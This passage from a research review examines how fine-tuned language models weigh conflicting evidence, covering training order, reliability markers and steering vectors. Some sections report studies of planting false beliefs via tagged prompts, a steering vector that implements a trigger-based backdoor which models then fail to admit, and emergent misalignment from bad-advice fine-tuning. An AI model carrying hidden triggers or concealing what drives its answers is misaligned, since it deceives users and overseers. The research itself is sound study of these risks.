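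The model's preference for newspapers may not reflect trust, because it also learned formal texts faster when nothing contradicted them. The researchers added other people whose newspaper and novel biographies conflicted, along with biographies in a neutral style that supported one version or the other. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral texts supported both styles equally often, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. The people in the test had no neutral biographies, so the model must have applied to them what it had learned about the styles from the others. If it had preferred newspapers only because they were easier to learn from, the preference should have persisted.

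The same method created a preference for invented newspapers, and it worked even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to associate familiar marks of authority with reliability. On this view, a model prefers newspapers because their contents agreed with other texts in pretraining. The experiments show that agreement can produce such a preference in fine-tuning, but they did not test whether it did so in pretraining.

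A word's familiar meaning can still affect how it works as a newly learned marker. Jia and Wu trained a model to choose the answer marked "Reward", then replaced that word with others at test time. Words related to reward had the strongest effect, "Florp" and "Temperature" had less, and "Cost" had the least, though the order varied across models and prompt templates. To measure only learned reliability, experimenters should use random strings as markers and swap them between runs.

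A learned mark can also override facts from pretraining. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each placed in a "facts" tag at the start of the prompt. The documents always presupposed the tagged claim, so the tag was perfectly reliable. The researchers included some true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

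The researchers then put new false claims in the tag. The model acted on them, without mentioning the tag, in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. But under pressure, the model gave up the claims more often than models trained on documents about a single claim. It may have learned to follow the tag without mentioning it, which would be a shortcut. The later stage of training makes this harder to rule out, because it directly rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag.

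Models can find it hard to discount a source in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, each with a predicted answer and a statement of how often the predictor was right. On questions with four options, the advice of a predictor that is right 25% of the time is worthless, and the choice of one that is never right can be ruled out. Both models still moved towards the predicted answer in both cases. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), repeating a table from one social media user weakened models' usual preference for government sources. Instructing the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but did not fully restore the preference.

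### Random errors and consistent ones

The last thing to vary is whether the minority of wrong documents agree with each other. The wrong documents about City 50337 could all give distances as if it were Tokyo, or each could use a different city chosen at random. If they all use Tokyo, they support a single rival conclusion. With random cities, no rival gets support from more than a few documents, so the model should easily infer Paris. A model that only counted how many documents disagreed with Paris would treat the two cases alike.

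Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar contrast by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, and in the other they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

To measure which solution the model preferred, Krestnikov calculated the correct answer's share of the probability:

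share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible false answer]

A model that matches the training frequencies scores exactly 50%. Half the solutions to each problem are correct, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.5 and the false answers share the other 0.5. The score is the same whether the model assigns that 0.5 to the error that occurred in training or spreads it over every possible error, because the formula adds the probabilities of all the false answers.

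The more common method compares the correct answer with a single false one, which gives the correct answer an unfair advantage. Suppose there are twelve possible errors and the model has not learned which one occurred. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the errors together are just as probable.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Correct answer beats a single random error |
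|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct answers over random errors. The smaller models' low scores do not show a preference for errors, because in a related experiment the smallest model gave about a third of the probability to false answers even after training only on correct solutions. With the false rule, no model favoured the correct answers. The scores were just below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable.

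When the proportions changed, the models favored the more common rule if the errors were consistent. They preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it accounted for 80%. Random errors had less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency matching.

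Krestnikov originally explained these results by compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, and the minimum description length principle favours the model with the smallest total:

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

One correct rule describes thousands of correct answers, but a model has to store random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the correct one, so neither has an advantage.

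This account is compatible with the Bayesian one. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows that the model with the shortest total description has the highest posterior probability. Compression supplies a prior that favours simple rules, and Bayes' rule combines that prior with the evidence.

Neither account explains why the correct share reached 59%. Because half the solutions were wrong, an ideal learner would give the false answers half the probability, even if it could not predict which one would appear. The extra nine points therefore reflect some limit or bias of the network, perhaps that it more easily learns the half of the data that follows a rule.

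A stronger version of the compression account failed. It predicted that models would reject longer false rules more strongly because those rules take more capacity to store. Krestnikov tested rules that required 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers, and the correct share in the largest model was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression as an interpretation, not a measured mechanism. The rule with one stored number is also an exception to the main result, since the model still preferred the correct answers even though the rule was perfectly consistent.

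Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. In the second case, the model still gave the correct answer more probability than the error that the digit indicated, so the lower share does not establish that it preferred the false answers. It may just have been less confident about the correct answer.

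These models had no pretraining, and the test used the same format as the training data. The results therefore show which answers a model reproduces, but not whether it would use a false rule to answer other kinds of question. To test this in the city task, an experimenter would have to compare the effects of the Tokyo minority and the random minority on questions about food or language.

### The same answer with different weight behind it

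Conflicting evidence can also reveal how firmly a model holds a conclusion. Suppose one learner has seen a coin land heads once in two flips and another has seen it land heads twenty times in forty. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally probable, both now expect heads with a probability of 0.5. If the next flip is heads, the first learner moves to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Their beliefs had the same content, meaning the current prediction, but different weight, meaning the number of new observations that would count as much as the prediction.

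Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured weight with evidence in the prompt. They gave models either a full record of a coin's flips or a summary of the counts, followed by m new flips. They repeated this with different proportions of heads and fitted the model's final estimate to

estimate = c + a × (old proportion of heads) + S × (new proportion of heads)

where c is a constant. The weight of the old belief is w = m × a/S. For an ideal learner this equals the number of old flips, however the prompt presents them.

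The researchers tested nine open-weight models, in which 64 flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. For six models, the researchers also matched records and summaries that led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 flips to each. In four of these models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record, and in one it moved 2.5 times as far with the record. Three models also did the task with written reasoning, which let them write down the counts first, and the 64 flips then counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in both forms.

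Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that models do not keep a count of the evidence behind an answer but work it out again from the text in the prompt. This makes fine-tuning an interesting case, because a fine-tuned model has no such text to reread. They propose comparing a model trained on evidence with one trained directly on the target probability, though they have not run the experiment. With the coin KLS, it could work like this:

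1. Fine-tune some models on 100 flips of KLS and others on 1,000, with 25%, 50% or 75% heads. Add flips of other coins so that all the models train for the same number of steps.
2. Fine-tune a further group directly on the probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
3. Ask about KLS in a held-out format, and keep models from the different groups whose answers match.
4. Train one copy of each model on 100 new flips of KLS with 25% heads, another on 100 with 75% heads, and a third on flips of an unrelated coin, to measure how much the model forgets.
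5. Ask the same question again and calculate w for each group.

An ideal learner that had seen 75% heads would give heads a probability of about 0.75 after either 100 or 1,000 flips. After 100 new flips with 25% heads, its estimate would drop to 0.50 if it had first seen 100 flips, but only to 0.70 if it had first seen 1,000. If the fine-tuned models moved equally far in both cases, their answers would not reflect how much evidence they had seen. For models trained directly on a probability, there is no single correct weight to give that probability against the new flips. But if they moved as far as the models trained on flips, the test would give no sign that training on flips had taught a model anything beyond the probability itself.

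The value of w also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate in the last stage would make every earlier belief look weak. Experimenters should therefore compare w between groups trained with the same settings, and not expect it to equal 100 or 1,000. The new flips always come last, so w would also be low in every group if recent documents had too much influence on the model.

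## Changing the order of the evidence

An experimenter can test whether recent documents have too much influence by training models on the same documents in different orders. If the documents are independent evidence about a fixed hidden value, a learner that follows Bayes' rule should reach the same conclusion whatever the order.

This test of exchangeability doesn't require the experimenter to know the prior or the likelihoods, but it takes a lot of compute in fine-tuning because each new order requires another run. When the evidence is in the prompt, as when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled it, the experimenter can test another order by querying the model again.

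The design needs two sets of evidence that support different answers, since documents that all support Paris would lead to Paris in any order. For the coin KLS, set A could contain 100 flips with 75 heads and set B 100 flips with 25 heads. One group of models trains on A and then B, another on B and then A, and a third on both sets shuffled together. All three take the same number of steps, with the same learning rate at each step. An ideal learner would conclude that KLS is fair regardless of the order. Two more groups should train on A alone and B alone, to show that each set changes the answers.

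Averages can hide order effects. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper, reordering twelve worked examples in the prompt left the average margin between the labels unchanged, but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the individual prompts. The experimenter should therefore compare the orders for each coin before averaging over coins.

### Recency in a very simple learner

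Fine-tuning moves the weights a little at each step. The simplest learner of this kind keeps one number, its estimate of the probability of heads, and moves it 5% of the way towards each result (1 for heads, 0 for tails):

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (result − old estimate)

Suppose an estimate of a coin's probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves 5% of the way toward 1 after each head and toward 0 after each tail. After 50 heads, its distance from 1 is 0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.04, so the estimate is about 0.96. Fifty tails then multiply the estimate by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, and it ends near 0.07. If the tails come first, it ends near 0.93. A Bayesian who starts with every bias equally probable ends at (50 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.5 in either order.

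The constant step size causes the difference. The last flip has a weight of 0.05 in the final estimate, and the flip fifty places earlier has a weight of 0.004. If the step shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of flips so far, every flip has the same weight and the estimate is a plain average. With steps of 1/(n + 2), the estimate equals the Bayesian answer after every flip. A learner that takes gradient steps can therefore be independent of order if its steps shrink at the right rate.

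Learning rates often shrink during fine-tuning, but the schedule depends on the planned length of training, not on the amount of evidence about each hidden value. The table shows how this affects the coin learner.

| Step size | 50 heads, then 50 tails | 50 tails, then 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Falls steadily from 10% to 0 over all 100 flips | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Falls from 10% to 0 over the first 50 flips, then again over the last 50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
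| 1/(n + 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who trains on A and B in separate jobs may restart the schedule without thinking about it, as in the third row. This restart alone brings back the full recency effect.

A model that favours recent evidence is not necessarily using a shortcut. The 5% learner has a single estimate of the hidden bias, which it could use to place bets, name the favoured side or state a probability. It acts on the latent variable but weights the evidence badly. Testing on held-out formats is more informative. Suppose a model trains on distances from Paris and then on distances from Tokyo, all labelled "City 50337". If it then names Tokyo and chooses a Japanese dish, both answers fit the city that the later documents support. If it names Tokyo but still chooses boeuf bourguignon, the name and the food probably depend on separate associations.

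The 5% learner would also pass the test that Falck and colleagues used on evidence in the prompt. If it generates flips from its own estimate and then learns from them, its estimate stays the same on average. A learner can have this property, called the martingale property, without being exchangeable, so the test can't replace changing the order of the evidence.

### Two conventions in several orders

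Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, comes closest to this design. Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Source A gave the normal answers, and source B gave answers that were one too high. Each source had 864 problems, with no overlap. Chen then tested the models on new problems and calculated B's share of the answers that fitted either convention.

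| Order of training | B's share, learning rate decays to zero | B's share, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B mixed within every step | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Alternating every step | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Alternating every 27 steps | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Alternating every 54 steps | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.87 | 0.85 |

With a decaying learning rate, training on all of B and then all of A gave a share of about 0.03. Models trained on only one source had shares of 0.04 for A and 0.87 for B. So a model trained on one source after the other split its answers between the conventions almost as if it had never been trained on the first source. The total number of answers that fitted either convention hardly changed, so the model had not become noticeably worse at mathematics.

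Shorter blocks, alternating every 54 steps with B last, had a large effect when the learning rate was constant and a small one when it decayed. Two researchers using different schedules could therefore train on the same data in the same orders and disagree about whether order matters.

Changing the schedule barely affected the result for full blocks, which Chen attributes to the length of the blocks. Another possible reason is that Chen trained on the two blocks in separate stages, each with its own decay. In the coin learner, restarting the decay is enough to preserve strong recency. Chen also tested a restart by splitting one decay into two without changing the order of the data, and B's share fell from 0.41 to 0.29. A difference between schedules can therefore look like an effect of order.

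### What a model stores about training order

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model keeps a record of when it learned something. They gave random aliases to 16,000 famous people and divided the people among six datasets of questions and answers about facts such as when the person behind an alias was born. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset after another, with five passes through each. They then asked the model a kind of question absent from this training, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations.

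For each stage, the researchers averaged the activations over that stage's aliases, then projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay nearly on a straight line, in the order of training. The researchers had chosen one axis to separate the first stage from the sixth, so those two were bound to be far apart, but this choice did not determine the order of the other four. An axis based only on stages five and six also ordered all six correctly. The lines from four separate runs with different aliases were roughly parallel.

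A linear classifier could tell first-stage aliases from sixth-stage aliases with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. The same effect appeared in Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was about 85% for Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA. The effect also appeared when the model saw more examples once each, so it did not require repetition.

The researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets to find out what the signal measures. That dataset's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the signal does not record when the model first saw an alias. Giving one stage fifteen passes instead of five also moved that stage's average further towards that end, so the signal reflects the amount of training as well as its timing.

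The signal also persisted through training that did not reward it. After 30 more passes through all six datasets shuffled together, the classifier still separated the first stage from the sixth with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. By then, all the aliases had appeared equally recently in training, so recency alone could not explain the remaining signal.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in two stages and then fine-tuned it to say which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra fine-tuning. The model can therefore use information about which stage an alias came from when training rewards it, but the experiment does not show that it uses this information without such training.

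Several sanity checks support the main result. The classifier's accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers had mixed all six datasets from the start, when they used a model without any fine-tuning, and when they shuffled the classifier's labels. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* raises the possibility that the signal reflects how well the model predicts, if its loss is lower on recent data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the stages on several measures of the model's confidence. This lowered the classifier's accuracy by a few points in some cases but left it well above chance, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

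The experiment does not show how a model resolves conflicting evidence, because the six datasets concerned different people and never contradicted each other. A model could store the order in which it saw the evidence but ignore that order when answering, or it could favour recent evidence without storing the order. The researchers leave conflicting data to future work.

One of their variations put every alias in both stages but used different questions about it in each. This is closer to the case of City 50337, where both sets of documents use the same code. A classifier then correctly identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training. A model may therefore contain much less information about which of two claims about City 50337 came later than the 90% result suggests.

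### Order as a training signal

The effect of order on a network goes beyond the weight of recent examples. Each training step changes the weights at which the next step computes its gradient. For one small step on A and one on B, without any optimiser memory, Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the difference between the two possible orders as approximately

weights after A then B − weights after B then A ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

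Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient for each source, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. For the coin learner, swapping a head with the tail next to it changes the estimate by 0.05², or 0.0025. Reversing a sequence of 50 heads followed by 50 tails takes 2,500 such swaps, and their small effects add up to the gap between 0.07 and 0.93.

In a network, these small differences can also add up to something that no single example contains. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained small networks from scratch to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. LeDoux used the same 300,000 training pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, in four different orders.

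| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the same in every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, the same in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01%, the level of chance |

In the first case, the order also visibly affected what the network learned. The network represented numbers with repeating waves, and the main wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. This frequency was already the strongest by the third pass, and it appeared with all six random seeds that LeDoux tried. The number 99 occurred only in the sorting rule, so the network had learned a property of the order.

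LeDoux also estimated that order accounted for about 85% of the size of each pass's total gradient, even when the data was reshuffled for every pass. Most of that contribution cancels out over many reshuffled passes, so the figure does not mean that 85% of what a network learns comes from order.

LeDoux tested the freshly shuffled order with only one seed, and one of the six seeds for the sorted order failed to reach high accuracy within 700 passes. With the much smaller divisor 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, fresh shuffling also worked, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster. Chen suggests that order matters less in a pretrained model because it already has most of the structure it needs, but neither study varied the amount of pretraining to test this.

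The result is a reason to reshuffle the documents on every pass and in every run of an experiment on latent variables. Sorting the file by distance or by known city could give the model a pattern that the documents themselves don't contain. If the model then named Paris, the experimenter could not be sure that it had relied on the distances alone.

### When order should matter

Exchangeability is the right standard only when the hidden value is fixed. If the value can change, a rational learner should give recent evidence more weight. For a coin whose bias drifts by about 2.6 percentage points per flip, the 5% learner is approximately right and the Bayesian who counts all flips equally is mistaken. Chen's models might likewise have been right to follow the later convention if conventions tend to change, though nothing in the problems showed whether this convention had changed.

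Pretraining could in principle teach a model to favour what it saw recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that if documents on the same topic tend to come close together in training, tracking recency would help predict the next ones. But the explanation requires pretraining data to be in a non-random order, which they consider a reason to doubt it.

Earlier text can also affect how a learner should interpret later text. If a document states that the following distances are in miles, moving it to the end changes its meaning, so the order is part of the evidence. If it instead states that all distances from a certain source are in miles, an ideal learner would reach the same conclusion in either order, because it could go back and reinterpret the earlier figures. A model in fine-tuning cannot reread earlier documents, so it may do better when the explanation comes first. The experiment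 with reliability tags used this order, teaching the model what the tags meant before showing it the new definitions.

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing a hidden value that cannot change, such as the location of a city or the rule behind a function, and by leaving out words such as "previous", "now" and "from here on". If the hidden value can change, each document should state its date, and the dates should be independent of the training order. For example, half of the models could train on the documents dated 2020 last, and the other half on those dated 2024 last. A model that tracks the hidden value over time should give the 2024 value in both cases, while a model that mainly favors recent training data should give the value from whichever documents it trained on last.

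When Chen explicitly marked the convention in each prompt, the effect of order fell from about five times the experiment's noise level to almost nothing. The markers indicated which convention applied, so the model no longer had to use the same one for every question.

### Schedules, optimisers and forgetting

Early and late documents can have unequal influence even when they get equal numbers of training steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models pretrained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfitted the end of the training data. Models whose learning rate fell to zero did not, and had their lowest loss on data from slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that, with the AdamW optimiser, the part of the data that the final model fits best also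 depends on batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). These settings should therefore be the same for every order, and the comparison is worth repeating with a second learning-rate schedule.

The AdamW optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, so each document continues to affect the weights for several steps after the model sees it. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated that over a window of 16 steps, a gradient from the first step has a weight of 0.815 in the final result, compared with 0.100 for one from the last step. This reduces any advantage the last documents have from being recent, because training stops before they have had their full effect.

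Optimiser memory also changes how order effects depend on the learning rate. Over a short window, halving the rate cuts the effect of reordering to about a quarter if the optimiser has no memory, but only to about half with AdamW. Experimenters can reduce the problem by ending every run with the same short stretch of unrelated text. If they reset the optimiser between stages, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, they need to reset it at the same point in the shuffled runs.

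Forgetting can also look like a judgement about the evidence. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. Interleaving the two skills gave scores 4.8 percentage points higher than training on one after the other, and forgetting of the first skill accounted for 76% of the difference. The skills did not contradict each other, so a model can forget earlier material even when nothing later conflicts with it. In the city task, the first stage should therefore include documents about another code, such as the one for New York, that does not appear in later training. If the model has also forgotten that code by the end, its preference for Tokyo over Paris is little evidence about how it weighs conflicting documents.

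Finally, a difference between two orders may be due to chance. The largest order effect that Chen and colleagues found was 6.2 points, but when they ran the same comparison twice more, they got 1.0 and −1.5. For comparisons between two training set-ups, Sweeney gives the number of shuffled runs that each needs as about

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation due to order and Δ is the true difference between the set-ups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In one comparison of two mixtures of mathematics and code, Δ was about half of σ, so each mixture would have needed about 65 runs. A recency effect as large as the one from Chen's full blocks would be obvious after a few runs, but a mild tendency to overweight recent documents could take dozens to detect.

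## What is changed inside the model

The tests so far change the training data and observe the model's answers. When a model's weights are available, researchers can also compare its internal state before and after fine-tuning. This could help determine whether the model's answers about the hidden city's name, country and food all depend on one change or on several separate ones, which the answers alone do not show.

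### Adapters, added vectors and probes

A language model passes the tokens of a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations, which later layers use and modify. This list is a vector, so it has a direction and a length.

LoRA's addition to a layer's weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the output becomes

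W x + (α / r) B A x

where α is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. With rank 1, A x is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of B's one column. It can add more at some tokens than at others, but always along the same line. With rank 64, it can add any combination of 64 vectors.

A steering vector is a fixed vector d that the experimenter multiplies by a strength m and adds to the activations v, giving v + m d. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, and changes nothing in the model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

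### One added vector

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Locations and Functions tasks, and on choices that were always risky or always safe. For the risky or safe choices, the model had to identify its own disposition. They used rank-64 adapters in every layer or in only one.

For risky and safe choices, a single adapter around layer 22 did as well as adapters in every layer. For the hidden city and function, the all-layer adapters produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, but a single adapter produced it when placed in layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 and in layer 15 for Tokyo. The researchers think a single adapter was less likely to overfit. Reporting the best layer for each task makes single adapters look somewhat better than they are, particularly for Tokyo, where only layers 14 to 16 worked. Still, a researcher who tried only all-layer adapters could have concluded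 that Gemma could not infer a city from distances.

The one-layer adapters also made much simpler changes than their rank allowed. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training document and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared all 780 pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The absolute value was almost always close to 1, so the adapter was adding multiples of one vector at nearly every token in both texts.

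Absolute cosine similarity does not show that the adapter added the same amount each time, because it ignores length and sign. The researchers therefore extracted the common direction and added it at a constant strength. On the Functions task, this also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than the adapter.

They then trained a steering vector directly, without adapters, and kept the rest of the model frozen. For the city and the function, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. These vectors did as well as the adapters or better, so a few thousand numbers were enough to reproduce the generalisation.

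One vector can be enough here because each model had only one hidden value to learn. The models in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities at once, and a vector added equally at every token could not give five codes different meanings. Even with one city, a useful test would be to ask the fine-tuned model about a code absent from training. If it names Tokyo again, the adapter has not connected Tokyo with a particular code.

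Many different vectors can evidently produce the same answers. Adding the difference between the model's activations on "London" and on "City 12345" in an early layer works, as does adding the learned vector for London. But in the Functions task, the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with differences calculated in this way, and it was no higher for the matching function than for the others. Vectors from runs with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another.

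The vectors were also hard to interpret. The words closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". None of the words closest to the Tokyo vector had any visible connection with Tokyo.

In a final task, the model learned a backdoor, which made it take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. A single vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this behaviour too. The vector seems to change what the last token retrieves from the earlier text, so that it picks up the trigger if there is one. But models fine-tuned with either adapters or vectors did worse than the original when asked whether they had a backdoor. One added vector can therefore produce the trained behaviour without any out-of-context reasoning, so finding one in a model is not evidence of latent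 inference.

The vectors are at least specific to what the model learned. When Bozoukov and colleagues extended the method to insecure code, the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code had an average similarity near zero. Adding a vector from one task produced accurate self-descriptions on the other only 10% to 22% of the time. (Their adapters had rank 1, so they could only ever add multiples of one vector.)

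### Whether adding a vector is inference

Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the hidden concept, that many of its abilities draw on this representation, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it.

This can be seen as a form of inference, since no single document identifies Tokyo. Each training step changes the vector slightly, and over thousands of documents the changes that fit most of them add up, while the others tend to cancel out. The vector is the conclusion, and a conclusion need not require a complicated change. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses a similar method, adding new words to a frozen model's vocabulary and training only their vectors, so that each word gets its meaning from the texts that follow it.

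A calculation by Bigelow and colleagues supports this view. Suppose that a probe with weights w and a constant b can read the log-odds of a concept from the activations v:

log-odds = w · v + b

After adding a steering vector, the log-odds are

w · (v + m d) + b = old log-odds + m (w · d)

The shift in log-odds is the same for every prompt, as if the model had started with different prior odds. A shift of 3 nats, for example, raises a probability of 5% to about 51%, and one of 50% to about 95%. In their experiments, the log-odds rose roughly in proportion to the strength m, until the vector became too strong. In fine-tuning, the evidence comes before the question, so its total effect could reasonably appear as a changed prior when someone asks about the city.

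The same equation also supports the view that the vector is a shortcut. Only the product w · d matters, so any vector with a large enough component along w has the same effect, even one an experimenter constructed by hand. Wang and colleagues mention that other researchers have trained steering vectors on as little as one example. On this view, training strengthens whatever vector reduces errors on the training answers, without any weighing of evidence, and the model's existing concept of Tokyo accounts for the rest of the model's behavior.

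This also suggests why different seeds can give such different vectors. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with w and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity with each other is only about 0.04, but they shift the log-odds equally if they have the same length. Wang and colleagues started each vector in a random direction, and part of that starting vector may have remained.

The two views differ less than they seem to on the modest claim that the model acts on the latent variable. If one vector at the code name changes the answers about the city's name, country and food, those answers have a common source, as latent inference requires. The views still differ on whether training involved weighing the evidence.

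Varying the amount of evidence could help settle this. Suppose some models train on 100 flips of the coin KLS and others on 1,000, with 70% heads and the same number of training steps in both groups. If training takes the amount of evidence into account, the vector should shift the log-odds that KLS favours heads much further after 1,000 flips. The shift should be about the same in both groups if training only fits the answers, because the vector should stop growing once the model predicts heads 70% of the time.

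The two views also lead to different predictions when the model has no concept for a value, such as a point in the empty ocean. If fine-tuning selects among existing concepts, distances from that point should be harder to learn than distances from Paris, and the model might settle on a nearby place it knows. If fine-tuning can use any push that fits the answers, the two should be about equally easy to learn. On either view, we would not expect the model to name a local dish, since, as Bigelow and colleagues point out, steering cannot strengthen a concept the model does not represent.

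### Values without an existing concept

The closest evidence comes from the fictional cities that Park placed in the Atlantic. After training on distances, the new cities failed to transfer to other tasks, as one would expect if fine-tuning can settle on any push that fits the training data. But they did transfer after training on angles, which shows that fine-tuning can sometimes build a usable new representation rather than only select an existing concept. The difference may lie in the tasks. When Park trained separate networks on one task each, distances produced representations particularly unlike those from the other tasks. The similarity between two tasks' representations also partly predicted how well the new cities transferred from one to the other.

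In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether any consistent vector would be enough. They trained small networks on geometric tasks about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate the angle between two line segments. Each fine-tuning question used cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

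In one version, the researchers added a vector based on each city's true coordinates whenever its code number appeared, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, each city still had its own consistent vector and the networks still learned the fine-tuning task, but accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at 0.17. Transfer evidently required vectors that matched the cities' actual geometry. This is only indirect evidence about vectors learned in fine-tuning, because the added vectors were also present throughout pretraining.

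The same study also compared 278 networks without added vectors that differed only in their pretraining seed. They had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A failure to generalise may therefore be specific to one pretrained model, which is another reason for caution about negative results.

### A persona that existed before training

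Emergent misalignment raises the same dispute about inference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two accounts of it. In the first, bad advice is evidence about the kind of author who writes it, and the model draws on its representation of that author whatever the subject. In the second, the weight changes that improve the model's performance on the training task also happen to change its answers on other subjects.

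Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used these differences to find four directions for each of four subjects, including sports and programming. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and were mostly distinct from the directions for writing style.

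Nadaf then removed the shared persona directions from the model's activations or added them, using random directions as a control. Without intervention, the model fine-tuned on bad advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 27.7% of the time.

| Intervention | Harmful answers, persona directions | Harmful answers, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
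| Removed only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4%, rising with strength | None |

The random vectors that Nadaf added had the same length as the persona vector, so the size of the added vector alone did not cause the harmful answers. But these results do not show that training involved weighing evidence, because Nadaf set the persona vector's strength by hand.

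The control for removal is weaker because four random directions out of 5,120 contain on average less than 0.1% of the model's activity, and the persona directions may contain far more. Nadaf did not run a control that removed a matching share of activity. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all.

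Nadaf also tested more directly whether the model treats bad code as evidence about its author. If it does, the same code should have less effect when the user requests it for teaching. At the first training step, this educational version did push the model slightly less towards harmful answers, by about 7% of the push common to both versions. But ordinary chat data pushed it further than insecure code did. After training, the models trained on the educational version gave harmful answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the plain version, which is the opposite of the predicted order.

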